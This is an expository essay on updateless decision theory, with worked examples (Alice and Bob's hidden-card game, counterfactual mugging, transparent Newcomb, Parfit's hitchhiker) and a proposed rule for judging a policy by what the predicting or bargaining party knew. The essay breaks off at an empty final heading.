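# Evaluating Policies from What a Predictor or Counterparty Knew

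## Why it can pay to choose as if you knew less

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the textbook version, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called its utility, to each outcome, then takes the action with the highest utility on average. Its full prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, before it observes anything. When it observes something, it updates, replacing its earlier probabilities with new ones that take the observation as given. For example, someone who thinks a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails stops planning for tails after seeing heads.

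It is usually sensible for an agent to use everything it knows when it chooses. This can go wrong when another party forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast, because the forecast may cover what the agent would do in situations that never come about. An agent that ignores those situations as soon as it learns that it is not in them can end up worse off. Updateless decision theory is a family of proposals for avoiding this loss. Wei Dai set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Roughly, the agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned certain facts. Such a theory needs a rule for which facts to set aside, and one answer is to set aside only those the other party could not respond to.

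### Alice, Bob and a hidden card

A simple card game shows the effect. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted it in June 2018, according to LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) retells it with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she holds, so she wants Bob to state a low p. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

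Bob minimizes his expected penalty by announcing the probability he believes. If he thinks the card is High with probability q, his expected penalty from announcing p is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = q. He is in the next room and cannot see Alice's face, but he reasons about her well enough to work out her policy, which is her plan for what to do given each possible observation, here each card. They play once, so she has no reputation to protect.

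If Alice draws Low and shows the card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible outcome. So if she looks at her card and then picks the best action, she shows every Low card. Bob knows this, so when she draws High and hides it, he concludes that the card is High and says 1, and she loses a dollar. Her four deterministic policies compare as follows.

| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
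|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low, hide High | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show both | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide Low, show High | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Demski and Garrabrant give the averages for showing only Low cards and for never showing; the other two rows follow by the same reasoning. The last policy is the only one under which Bob learns nothing about the card, so his probability that it is High stays at one half, and Alice loses 25 cents every time.

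In this reconstruction, the reason is that Alice's loss depends on the square of Bob's estimate, p. Whatever policy she follows, Bob's honest estimates average one half over many deals, since half the cards are High. Her average loss is therefore 1/4 + Var(p), or 25 cents plus the variance of Bob's estimates, which measures how widely they scatter around one half. If she always stays silent, the variance is zero. If her policy reveals the card, p is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which adds another 25 cents. Showing only half of her Low cards is still worse than silence, because Bob then puts two thirds on High whenever he sees nothing, and she loses about 33 cents on average.

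When Alice draws the Low card, she is right that showing it saves her 25 cents. But Bob relies on her reasoning this way when she draws High, and by then she can do nothing about it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that before the deal, she would want to commit visibly to keeping her card hidden. An updateless Alice doesn't need to make that commitment, because she does what she would have committed to.

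This costs her money half the time. When she sees a Low card, she gives up 25 cents that she could certainly have kept, and only a hypothetical Alice with a High card benefits. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a predictor named Omega asks for money after a coin has already landed the wrong way. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* discusses how the two most common theories of choice handle that puzzle. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it is a sign of. Agents that follow either theory will refuse Omega when the request comes, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that one should commit in advance if one can, but they disagree about what to do if one didn't.

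The case for secrecy also depends on Bob drawing conclusions from Alice's silence. Suppose instead that he says one half whenever he sees no card, whatever Alice's policy is. Showing Low cards then costs her nothing on those deals and hiding High ones costs her 25 cents, for an average of 12.5 cents, half of what she loses by never showing. If Alice judges whole policies before the deal, she will show this Bob her Low cards. So secrecy was better in the original game because of Bob's response rule, meaning the way his behaviour depends on his information and on her policy, and not because secrecy is better in general.

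### Choosing a policy first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two ways of choosing that conflict in the card game. An agent can condition on what it has observed and then look for the best action, or it can first find the best policy and then take the action that policy prescribes for its observation. They call the second method policy selection and trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994.

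In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent first computes, for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it implements f. Nothing in this step depends on any input. The agent picks the mapping f\* with the highest total, and when an input X arrives it returns f\*(X). For Alice, the inputs are High and Low, the outputs are "show" and "hide", and f\* is the bottom row of the table.

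In Soares and Fallenstein's own example, a researcher who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code threatens it with a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only when quite sure of payment. After the release, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that conditions on the release pays, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus. An agent that compares "always pay" with "never pay" sees that the second policy prevents the release. Unlike Alice, who pays 25 cents on every deal, this agent never has to carry out the costly part of its policy, refusing after a release, if the prediction is good.

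Their general argument for policy selection is that an agent that chooses among policies can always behave like one that conditions on what it sees, because "do whatever looks best after conditioning on what you see" is itself one of the available policies. The reverse does not hold. The argument is correct, but it shows only that the policy-choosing agent does at least as well on average, by the probabilities it used to compare the policies and on its own picture of how others respond. If those probabilities are poor, the policy they favour may do worse than ordinary updating would have.

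### Setting a fact aside without ignoring it

An agent is updateless about a fact if it judges policies by probabilities that do not take the fact as given. Despite what the word suggests, such an agent doesn't have to ignore what it sees, since the best policy by those probabilities often involves reacting to the fact.

Dai's post gives the example of an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. Its predictions are scored logarithmically, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The agent does no explicit updating. It looks for the function from histories of draws to predictions that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best function is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is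 the same probability that someone who updated would give. In Dai's sample run, the agent starts at 0.5, moves to 0.44 and then 0.375 as two red balls come out, and gives red a probability of zero once only white balls remain.

An agent that really ignored the draws would answer 0.5 ten times and score −10. Dai's agent scores about −7.98. Nobody in this example forecasts the agent's predictions and acts on the forecast, so the best policy uses everything the agent can see.

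A single policy in the card game can include one choice that depends on Alice's card and another that doesn't. Suppose we add to the original game that Alice may also bet privately on her own card with a stranger who never speaks to Bob. Her best policy before the deal is to bet on whichever card she sees and show Bob nothing. She uses her knowledge of the card when she bets, but she judges the whole policy without assuming either card.

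### How far to rewind

In the card game, the right vantage point clearly seems to be the moment before the deal, when Alice knows the rules and what Bob is like, but not her card. Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to doubt that agents in general can go all the way back to their full prior. Updateless decision theory, they write, only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A realistic agent is smaller than the world it lives in and keeps having to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions.

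Setting aside too much knowledge can also cost money, even in a game as small as Alice's. Suppose she had assumed she would play a sharp Bob, but learned last week that she would play the dull one. If she chooses as if she hadn't learned this, she will hide her Low cards and lose 25 cents on average instead of 12.5. She should set aside what she knows about her card but keep what she has learned about Bob. Many intermediate agents are possible between one that takes everything it has learned as given and one that takes nothing as given, and the literature has not settled on one of them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) were still studying several versions of updateless decision theory in *Understanding Trust*.

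The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how far back one should rewind. An hour may be enough to reach a point before one learned some unwelcome news. But it is unclear why one should stop there and not in childhood, or before birth, and if before birth, whether the imagined agent knows any logic. Going back further also doesn't make the agent wiser. Many people held religious beliefs as children that they now reject, and would hardly want to bind themselves to whatever policy they would have chosen based on those beliefs. Carlsmith adds that a suitable stopping point may not exist. The agent may need to know that a predictor will make a certain offer without knowing how the predictor's coin fell. If it learned both at the same time, it may never have been in that state of knowledge, and neither may anyone else.

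The missing moment is probably the lesser of these worries. Suppose Alice hears the rules only after she has seen her card. She never knew the game without knowing the card, but the table of averages is the same, and so is Bob's reasoning about her. We can calculate from a state of knowledge that nobody was ever in. Choosing which state to calculate from is harder, and it gets harder the more gradually the relevant facts came in.

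*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (MBlume, 2009), a short LessWrong post, describes a version of Omega's offer in which the evidence arrives very gradually. In the usual version, the agent gets its probability of one half from a fair coin. MBlume replaces the coin with an urn that holds one marble, red or blue. If the marble is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 utilons (units of utility). If it is red, Omega pays 1,000, but only to someone who would have paid in the blue case. The agent has spent years investigating the marble, and its estimate has gone up and down. Unknown to the agent, a community has also been tracking the evidence and running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega shows the agent a chart of the prices. MBlume asks which information should fix the probability the agent uses to calculate whether to pay.

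The stakes are equal, so if r is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth 1,000 × (2r − 1) utilons on average. The policy gains 200 at an estimate of 0.6 and loses 200 at 0.4, so whether an agent pays could depend on which year's estimate it uses.

One commenter replied that the agent must, as usual, do the best it can with all the information it has. But by the time Omega asks for payment, the agent knows that the marble is blue. That sets r to zero, so the agent never pays, however good the offer looked beforehand. Another commenter conceded that looking into the urn after Omega has announced the colour "doesn't count", and said that the tricky part is deciding which partial information does. The same commenter noted that courts face this problem too, where it is known as hindsight bias. A court deciding whether an accident was foreseeable must ignore the fact that it happened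 and ask what the defendant could have known at the time. The law already specifies whose knowledge the court should consider and at what moment, whereas the urn problem involves several people who knew different things, and the moment could be chosen from a period of years.

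## The rule: judge a policy by what the other party could respond to

A court judging foreseeability knows whose knowledge counts and at what moment. Similarly, when an agent faces a predictor (a party that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do or would do) or a counterparty (someone who makes or considers a deal with the agent), what counts is what the other party knew when it decided how it would respond. No single paper sets out this rule in full. The steps and formula here are a reconstruction from forum posts, comments and essays that each contain part of it.

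1. Name the party whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy.
2. Find out what that party knew when it fixed its response rule.
3. Take that information as given, and nothing else.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected value by the resulting probabilities.
5. Do what that policy prescribes for what the agent has actually observed.

In the card game, the other party is Bob. Before the deal, he decided to work out Alice's policy and state his honest probability. He knew the rules then and what sort of reasoner he was, but not the card. So when Alice chooses a policy, she takes the rules and how well Bob reasons as given, but not the card, and her best policy is never to show the card. If she knows she is playing the dull Bob, who says one half whenever he sees no card, she takes that as given too, because Bob knows it himself.

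The moment in step 2 matters because Bob states his number after Alice has shown or hidden her card. What he knows by then depends partly on her policy, so she can't take it as given when choosing the policy. If she did, a Low card she had shown him would count as given, and showing it would again look like a free 25 cents.

### The formula

Let ω stand for a possible situation and P for the agent's full prior. An information cell is a set of situations that a given party cannot tell apart, and C is the other party's cell at the moment when it fixed its response rule. Let U(f, ω) be the agent's utility in situation ω if its policy is f, including the effects of whatever the other party does in response to f. The agent then picks the f that maximizes

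E[U(f) | C] = Σ P(ω | C) · U(f, ω),

where the sum runs over the situations in C. The weights P(ω | C) are the agent's effective prior. An agent that updates in the ordinary way uses its own cell in place of C, and an agent that judges policies by its full prior sums over every situation there is.

C must leave out anything the party knows about the policy itself, such as a predictor's forecast that the agent will cooperate. If C included that forecast, the agent would take it as given and conclude that it could now do as it liked.

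In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, much can depend on the choice of cell. An agent sees two boxes and may take one or both. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million there if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand behind. If the agent sees the million, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. However, the predictor made its forecast before it filled the box, so it could not have known that the box would be full. Under the rule, the agent therefore sets aside what it sees. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the expected payoffs: $11,000 for an agent that always takes both boxes, and $990,010 for one that leaves the thousand behind whenever it sees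 the million.

They write the two standard ways of calculating expected utility as

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]  and  E[U | do(D̃ = δ)].

In the first expression, the agent chooses a decision D and conditions on its observations. In the second, it chooses a decision rule D̃, which amounts to a policy when there is only one decision to make, and conditions on nothing. The "do" marks a variable that the agent imagines setting from outside. They point out that switching to decision rules isn't enough if the agent still conditions on its observations, because an agent that takes the full box as given will still want the extra thousand. Their classification also separates evidential, causal and functional theories, but it allows only two positions on updating, which are to condition on all the observations or on none. In the same notation, the rule would be E[U | do(D̃ = δ), C], where C is only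 part of what the agent knows.

The formula also works only if the other party's response is a function of the whole policy. Suppose the predictor filled the box exactly when it expected the agent to take one box, and the agent took one box only if the million was missing. Every forecast would be wrong, so U(f, ω) would be undefined for this policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the prediction depend on the decision rule, as it does when the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

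*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a "dependence function", which takes the agent's policy and returns the behaviour of each part of the world that depends on it. This is effectively a response rule, and it need not be reliable. In one example, the boxes are closed and the predictor is only 75% accurate, but taking one box still yields $750,000 on average, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

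They also describe a case that the choice of C does not settle, in which the predictor works from the agent's genes. A causal decision theorist who imagines making a commitment at any time after birth will still take both boxes, because no commitment made then can change the genes. One who imagines intervening before birth may take only one box. The rule assumes that the forecast depends on the agent's policy, but the agent still has to decide whether to treat it that way, because the party's information fixes only the weights in the sum.

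### Christiano's version

The AI researcher Paul Christiano comes closest to stating the rule in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). To act with integrity, he picks the action whose consequences he likes best while pretending that picking it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it. Suppose a friend has told him a secret and he is tempted to pass it on. He considers what would have happened if the friend had known he would do so. In many cases, the friend would never have told him. Although he has already heard the secret, he decides "as if I did not yet know whether you would share it".

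Here the friend is the other party, and Christiano sets aside the fact that the friend confided in him, because the friend could not have taken that fact as given when deciding whether to confide. Suppose, for illustration, that hearing the secret is worth 10 to Christiano and passing it on would add 3. If he would keep the secret, he gets 10. If he would pass it on, and the friend foresees this with probability q and so doesn't confide, he gets 13(1 − q) on average. Passing it on is therefore the better policy only if q is below 3/13, or about 23%.

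Christiano's pretence amounts to setting q to 1, which overstates what most friends can foresee, but he defends it as an approximation. People form expectations of him from their dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, reasoning about what he might do, and reading his manner. Each of these gives him a reason to act with integrity, and together they must account for everything people expect of him, so he thinks the pretence leads to basically the same decisions. He adds that a small chance of detection doesn't help the person misbehaving much. If Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob misbehaving instead of 50%, she may draw a conclusion about ten times as strong when she does catch him.

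These are plausible reasons for being trustworthy, but many concern ordinary cause and effect. If a leak damages his reputation, people will tell him fewer secrets in the future, and an agent that takes everything it knows as given will count that loss too. He has to set aside some of what he knows only because the friend's forecast covers this decision.

Christiano also mentions cases where the pretence fails. If he and someone else were trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that choosing 17 makes the other person know that he is someone who picks 17. The formula handles this case correctly without an exception, because it uses the other person's actual response rule. If she can't foresee his number, her guess is the same whatever his policy is. A commenter on the post made the related objection that people will trust us to the extent that we respect society's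 usual standards of integrity, even if some other standard would be better. That is a claim about how people actually respond, and anyone using the rule has to get such facts right.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, posted on LessWrong as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano says that, as a first approximation, one should consider both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that one would make it. He says this looks "kind of silly" at first, but that the complicated analysis ends up closer to it than one would have guessed. When he returned to the essay six years later, he was less sure of the details but still broadly endorsed it.

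### When the rule agrees with the full prior

If the rule takes more as given than the full prior does, it might seem that it must sometimes do worse by the full prior's standards. It doesn't if two conditions hold:

- **(i)** The agent knows at least what the party knew.
- **(ii)** Nothing that happens in one of the party's cells depends on what the agent would do in another.

The proof is short. Call the party's possible cells C₁, …, Cₙ. For any policy f,

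E[U(f)] = Σ P(Cₖ) · E[U(f) | Cₖ].

By condition (i), each observation the agent might make belongs to exactly one of the party's cells. The policy therefore splits into parts f₁, …, fₙ, where fₖ covers the observations that can occur in Cₖ. By condition (ii), the term for Cₖ depends only on fₖ. The agent can choose each part without affecting any other term, so the sum is maximized exactly when every term with a positive weight is maximized. Under the rule, the agent maximizes the term for the cell the party was actually in, so it does what some best policy under the full prior prescribes. Two best policies may prescribe different actions, but only if they tie.

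Suppose Alice initially thinks Bob is sharp with probability 0.9 and dull with probability 0.1, and she will find out which before the deal. Her best policy under the full prior is to show nothing to a sharp Bob, at a cost of 25 cents, and to show a dull Bob her Low cards, at a cost of 12.5 cents. Her average loss is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 12.5 = 23.75 cents. If she applies the rule after finding out about Bob, she makes the same choices without using the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. This helps an agent that can't foresee every kind of opponent, because it needs sensible probabilities only for the situations that its actual opponent couldn't tell apart.

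The same argument works with the agent's own cells in place of the party's. If what happens after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, ordinary updating agrees with the full prior. This is usually the case, so using everything one knows is normally sound. Alice's game is different because her loss with a High card depends on what she would have done with a Low one. She has to judge High and Low together, but she can still judge sharp and dull Bobs separately.

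Now suppose condition (i) fails because Alice never finds out which Bob she is playing, although he knows. Maximizing separately for each of his cells gives her conflicting instructions for a Low card, so she has to average over the two Bobs instead. Never showing costs her 25 cents with either Bob. Showing only Low cards costs 50 cents with a sharp Bob and 12.5 with a dull one, so it is better only if the chance of a sharp Bob is below one third. Condition (i) also fails in XOR blackmail, a puzzle in which a blackmailer knows something about the victim's house that the victim does not.

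If condition (ii) fails, the rule and the full prior can lead to different choices. Suppose a sharp Bob also works out how Alice would treat a dull Bob, and charges her 10 cents if she would show a dull Bob her Low cards. Under the full prior, showing them saves her 0.1 × 12.5 = 1.25 cents on average but costs her 0.9 × 10 = 9 cents, so she should hide them from everybody. Under the rule, once she and Bob both know that he is dull, she takes his dullness as given and shows him the card. The sharp Bob is responding to what she would do in a situation he has ruled out, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging if it already knows how the coin fell when it fixes its offer.

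Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines a fair problem for an updateless theory as one in which the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input it might receive. For a theory that updates, the payoff in a fair problem depends only on the agent's behaviour given the inputs it actually received. The rule suits an intermediate class of problems, in which the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input that the other party hadn't ruled out.

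A similar result appears in a part of decision theory unrelated to forecasting. Grünwald and Halpern (2007) consider an agent who is unsure which of several probability distributions is correct and wants to make her worst expected result as good as possible. They treat this as a game against an adversary who picks the distribution, and they compare an adversary who knows what the agent will observe with one who doesn't. In one of the two games, the agent sometimes does best to ignore her observation. The adversary doesn't read the agent's mind, so the result doesn't prove the rule, but the right use of an observation still depends on what the adversary knew.

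### Whose probabilities?

"What the party knew" could mean more than one thing. The formula uses the agent's probabilities, conditioned on the party's evidence. One could instead use the party's own probabilities, or condition only on shared information, meaning what all the parties know, know that the others know, and so on.

The agent's probabilities can differ from the other party's even when both have the same evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob both know which shop the deck came from, but Bob thinks the card is High with probability 0.8 and Alice thinks the probability is 0.5. If she never shows the card, Bob says 0.8 and she loses 64 cents every time. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing with a Low card and a dollar with a High one. That averages 50 cents by her probabilities, so she should show her Low cards, but 80 cents by Bob's, so she should hide them.

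Alice should use her own probabilities. Bob's beliefs already affect the calculation, because they are the reason he says 0.8. If she also used them to weight the outcomes, she would choose a policy that she expects to cost her 14 cents more. If she has good reason to think Bob knows more about decks than she does, she should change her own probabilities first. The same distinction applies to the puzzle of the marble and the prediction market. The market's prices can matter because Omega had them as evidence when it fixed its offer, but the agent doesn't have to adopt them as its own probabilities.

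### Sharing knowledge without a shared past

A comment on Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) makes the case for shared information. In Dai's puzzle, an agent cares only about the number of paperclips. Omega tells it that, because the millionth digit of pi is odd, it has been given control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given an agent that cares only about staples control of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The paperclip agent checks the digit and confirms that it is odd. The staples agent then asks for control of the universe. It argues that both would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit, since a one-half chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is better than a one-half chance of 10¹⁰.

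The commenter notes that an agent may not be around early enough to commit in advance, and that it would have to plan for every possible detail of the future. But agents can also coordinate in the present. Each reasons from what they all know, arrives at the same joint strategy, and then uses its private knowledge to see what the strategy requires of it. According to the commenter, this works as long as the agents have a "shared state of knowledge" now, regardless of what they could have known together earlier. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to set aside only "one bit", the outcome of the coin. In Dai's puzzle, both agents know the digit, so they don't have to set it aside, and the paperclip agent keeps the universe.

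This answers Carlsmith's worry that there may never have been a moment when the agent knew about the offer but not about the coin, because no such moment is necessary. But it leaves open which agents have to share the knowledge, and this question soon came up in the thread. Another participant asked what the paperclip agent should do if Omega had described the deal before the agent could calculate the digit, and had offered it the chance to become an agent that would later give up control. Accepting seems right, and the commenter could no longer say what was wrong with the staples agent's argument. The commenter then suggested that four agents might have to coordinate: the two in the puzzle and a matching pair from the impossible world where the digit is even. The digit isn't common knowledge among all four, so they would have to set it aside. After changing position more than once, the commenter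 admitted to not knowing the correct decision.

So the comment supports a method but doesn't settle Dai's case, because the result depends largely on which agents are listed. In counterfactual mugging, the commenter's list includes the version of the agent that saw the coin land the other way, and that version doesn't share the agent's knowledge of how it fell. If the list contained only the agent and an Omega that had already seen the coin, both would know the outcome and the agent would keep that knowledge.

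If the list contains just the agent and the other party, conditioning on shared information has the advantage that condition (i) can't fail, because the agent always knows what is common knowledge. When Alice doesn't know which Bob she is playing, their shared cell contains both Bobs, and she averages over them as she should. Condition (ii) also holds if the other party reacts only to what the agent would do in situations that the party considers possible. The shared cell contains each of those situations and every situation that the agent couldn't tell apart from it, so the argument from the previous proof applies to the shared cells.

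The disadvantage is that two parties may have very little common knowledge. Alice and Bob may both know that Bob is sharp, but if he isn't sure that she knows, it isn't common knowledge. She then has to judge policies across both the case where he is sharp and the case where he isn't, so she again needs a probability for each. She needn't lose money, because her policy can still depend on what she knows about him. If there is enough doubt about who knows what, the shared cell may include nearly every possibility in the full prior.

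A later LessWrong comment instead describes the choice as deciding how much to forget, since in practice an agent that knows too little can't calculate a good policy. Deciding what to forget means choosing a more ignorant agent and following its decision. The commenter compares this to picking a trading partner, and suggests that the partner could be a moral principle or the common knowledge between oneself and someone else, as long as it takes the form of an agent. One should choose the partner for what it is, without looking at the policy it would recommend. Otherwise, an agent could try out different states of ignorance until it liked the answer, and it would be following no rule. An agent that takes the other party's information as its standard meets this requirement, because it can establish what the party knew before it works out which policy is best.

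### The other choices

The researcher Martín Soto has arranged the possible choices of which facts to set aside as a lattice. Each subset of the facts that an agent might learn is a possible commitment not to update on those facts. The empty subset gives ordinary updating, and the whole set gives an agent that updates on nothing. One commitment is more updateless than another if it includes all of the other's facts and at least one more. Many pairs can't be ranked. For example, an agent that sets aside only the card is neither more nor less updateless than one that sets aside only Bob's character.

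Suppose Alice's three facts are the card, whether Bob is sharp, and whether the stranger who takes private bets has turned up. Of these, Bob knows only whether he is sharp, so under the rule Alice sets aside the card and the stranger. She loses nothing by setting aside the stranger, since her policy can still be to bet if he is there.

Soto defines an agent as updating on a fact if its actions would have been different had the fact been different. By this definition, Alice updates on the card when she bets on it. The rule only requires her to judge the policy without assuming a particular card, so the lattice needs a slightly different interpretation here. Each subset now contains the facts that she doesn't take as given when she compares policies.

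A list of facts may still be too coarse to describe what a party knows. Bob might know that at least one of two things is true without knowing which. Three yes-or-no facts make eight possible situations, which can be sorted into cells in 4,140 ways, but the facts have only eight subsets. One can add "at least one of the two is true" to the list, but it is simpler to work with the party's cells directly.

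Soto doesn't think any one place in the lattice is right for every agent. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that letting a decision depend more on a piece of information helps the agent respond better in some situations but can also get it exploited, and that no universal rule independent of the agent's beliefs settles how much dependence is best. To use the rule about the other party's information, Alice must have beliefs about who is forecasting her, what they knew and how they respond, so the rule isn't a counterexample. If she mistakes a dull Bob for a sharp one, the rule will lead her to the wrong policy.

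Demski has described two risks for an AI deciding which facts to set aside. It may set aside too many and give up control to entities that we don't think of as existing, as the paperclip agent would if it handed over the universe, or set aside too few and miss out on cooperation that would have benefited it. He thought it better in principle to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to set aside. The rule captures one such intuition, that Alice should forget her card but not her opponent.

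*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a different rule, which depends on what kind of thing the agent has learned. Its agents stay updateless about which of the possibilities they have considered is true. When they become aware of a possibility they had never considered, they revise their prior to include it and then reconsider their plan. This covers cases where the other party's information leaves out the new possibility. Suppose it occurs to Alice halfway through the game that the cards might be marked, and Bob has never thought of this either. She can't use Bob's information to estimate how likely marked cards are, and her existing policy has no instruction for them. She has to revise her prior before she can again judge her policy by what Bob could respond to.

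## Parfit's hitchhiker: what the driver knew in the desert

Alice sets aside a fact that chance decided in the card game, but in Parfit's hitchhiker the agent has to set aside the fact that the other party saved her. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) introduced the case in *Reasons and Persons*, where he imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver there a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. A blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night.

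Parfit argues that the hitchhiker can't simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. To make the decision, he would have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests.

Parfit was examining the self-interest theory, which gives each person one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. He wasn't arguing that it is rational to pay. The example shows that someone who never does what is worse for himself can end up worse off than someone with a different disposition. Parfit denies that the theory therefore fails in its own terms, because it doesn't require the stranded man to keep the disposition that strands him. If he can make himself trustworthy, the theory requires him to do so. But the payment itself is still irrational under the theory, so the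 theory can require people to become disposed to act irrationally.

Decision theorists usually discuss a harsher version. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who will die if the driver leaves her, which is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a causal decision theorist sees nothing to gain by paying, and an evidential decision theorist thinks it would be bad news to learn that she was $1,000 poorer. Both know in the desert that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

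Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in another setting. The ride corresponds to the million, and the payment to the thousand that the agent leaves behind. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes, perhaps because one story emphasizes death and the other visible money. The hitchhiker also has a moral reason to pay, since refusing would betray the person who saved her life. To remove that reason, Joe Carlsmith suggests replacing the driver with a mean AI system that isn't conscious, demands that she burn the money, and destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine. Any remaining reason to pay must then come from the forecast.

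### What paying is worth

When the driver decides whether to take the hitchhiker, he knows that she is stranded, what he will charge and how well he can read her. He doesn't know that she will reach the city, because that depends on his decision, and he will take her only if he forecasts that she will pay. Under the rule, she can't take her arrival as given when she compares policies, even at the cash machine. All three readings of the rule agree on this, as long as "shared information" means what the two of them shared in the desert, because in the city they both know that they have arrived.

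Suppose, for illustration, that survival is worth $1,000,000 to her and that the driver charges $10,000. He forecasts correctly with probability p, whichever policy she has. If he leaves her, she gets nothing. The two policies are then worth

pay: p × 990,000

refuse: (1 − p) × 1,000,000.

Paying is better if p is above 1,000,000/1,990,000, or about 0.5025. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $980,100 on average and refusing is worth $10,000. The driver needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss because the price is small compared with the value of her life. If he charged $500,000, paying would be better only if he were right more than two thirds of the time.

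It matters that p applies to both policies. Suppose 99% of hitchhikers pay and a trusting driver takes everybody. His forecasts are right 99% of the time, but he would take a refuser just as readily, so refusing is worth the full $1,000,000. More generally, if he takes payers with probability a and refusers with probability b, paying is better when b is less than 0.99a. The agent needs to know how the driver's decision varies with her policy, and his overall accuracy may not show this.

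Carlsmith asks what policy the hitchhiker would choose from a much earlier standpoint. Perhaps she should commit to never getting into the car, even for free, to discourage her younger self from going on reckless trips into the desert. The rule avoids this conclusion because the driver already knows that the hitchhiker is in the desert, so the hitchhiker takes that as given. The conclusion would be harder to avoid if, before setting out, her younger self really had forecast how she would treat the driver. Her policy would then affect both her younger self and the driver, who knew different things.

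### An emergency in the city

Now suppose there is a 0.1 probability that an emergency in the city will make paying cost her $500,000 instead of $10,000, perhaps because she needs the cash immediately for something else. Neither of them knows in the desert whether this will happen, but she will find out before she decides whether to pay. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the driver works out her policy perfectly. He takes her if he thinks the chance of payment is high enough.

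| Her policy | Chance of payment if the driver puts the emergency at 0.1 | Chance of payment if he puts it at 0.2 | Worth to her if he takes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 100% | 100% | $941,000 |
| Pay unless there is an emergency | 90% | 80% | $991,000 |
| Pay only in an emergency | 10% | 20% | $950,000 |
| Never pay | 0% | 0% | $1,000,000 |

The last column uses her own probability of an emergency, 0.1. If the driver shares that estimate and needs an 85% chance of payment, he accepts "pay unless there is an emergency", and she should choose that policy. If he needs a 95% chance, he would leave her in the desert under that policy, so she has to choose "always pay". If an emergency then happens, paying him costs her $500,000, even though he never knew about the emergency.

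Whichever driver she meets, she judges policies without assuming that there is or isn't an emergency. But with the less demanding driver, her best policy still lets her keep the money in an emergency. If he had learned of the emergency while they were still in the desert, he would have left her there unless she was going to pay despite it. She would then have taken the emergency as given and paid, because her life is worth more than $500,000 to her.

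Suppose the driver who needs 85% thinks the chance of an emergency is 0.2. He now expects "pay unless there is an emergency" to get him paid only 80% of the time, so he too forces her to choose "always pay". Her own estimate hasn't changed, so she still values that policy at $941,000, although by his estimate it would be worth only $892,000. As when Alice and Bob disagreed about the deck, his probabilities determine which policies he will accept, but she values those policies using her own.

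These drivers force her to adopt "always pay" only if she can't randomize. If she could toss a coin to decide whether to pay in an emergency, and the driver who needs 95% could foresee this, that driver would accept a policy of paying in half of all emergencies, which would be worth $966,000 to her.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

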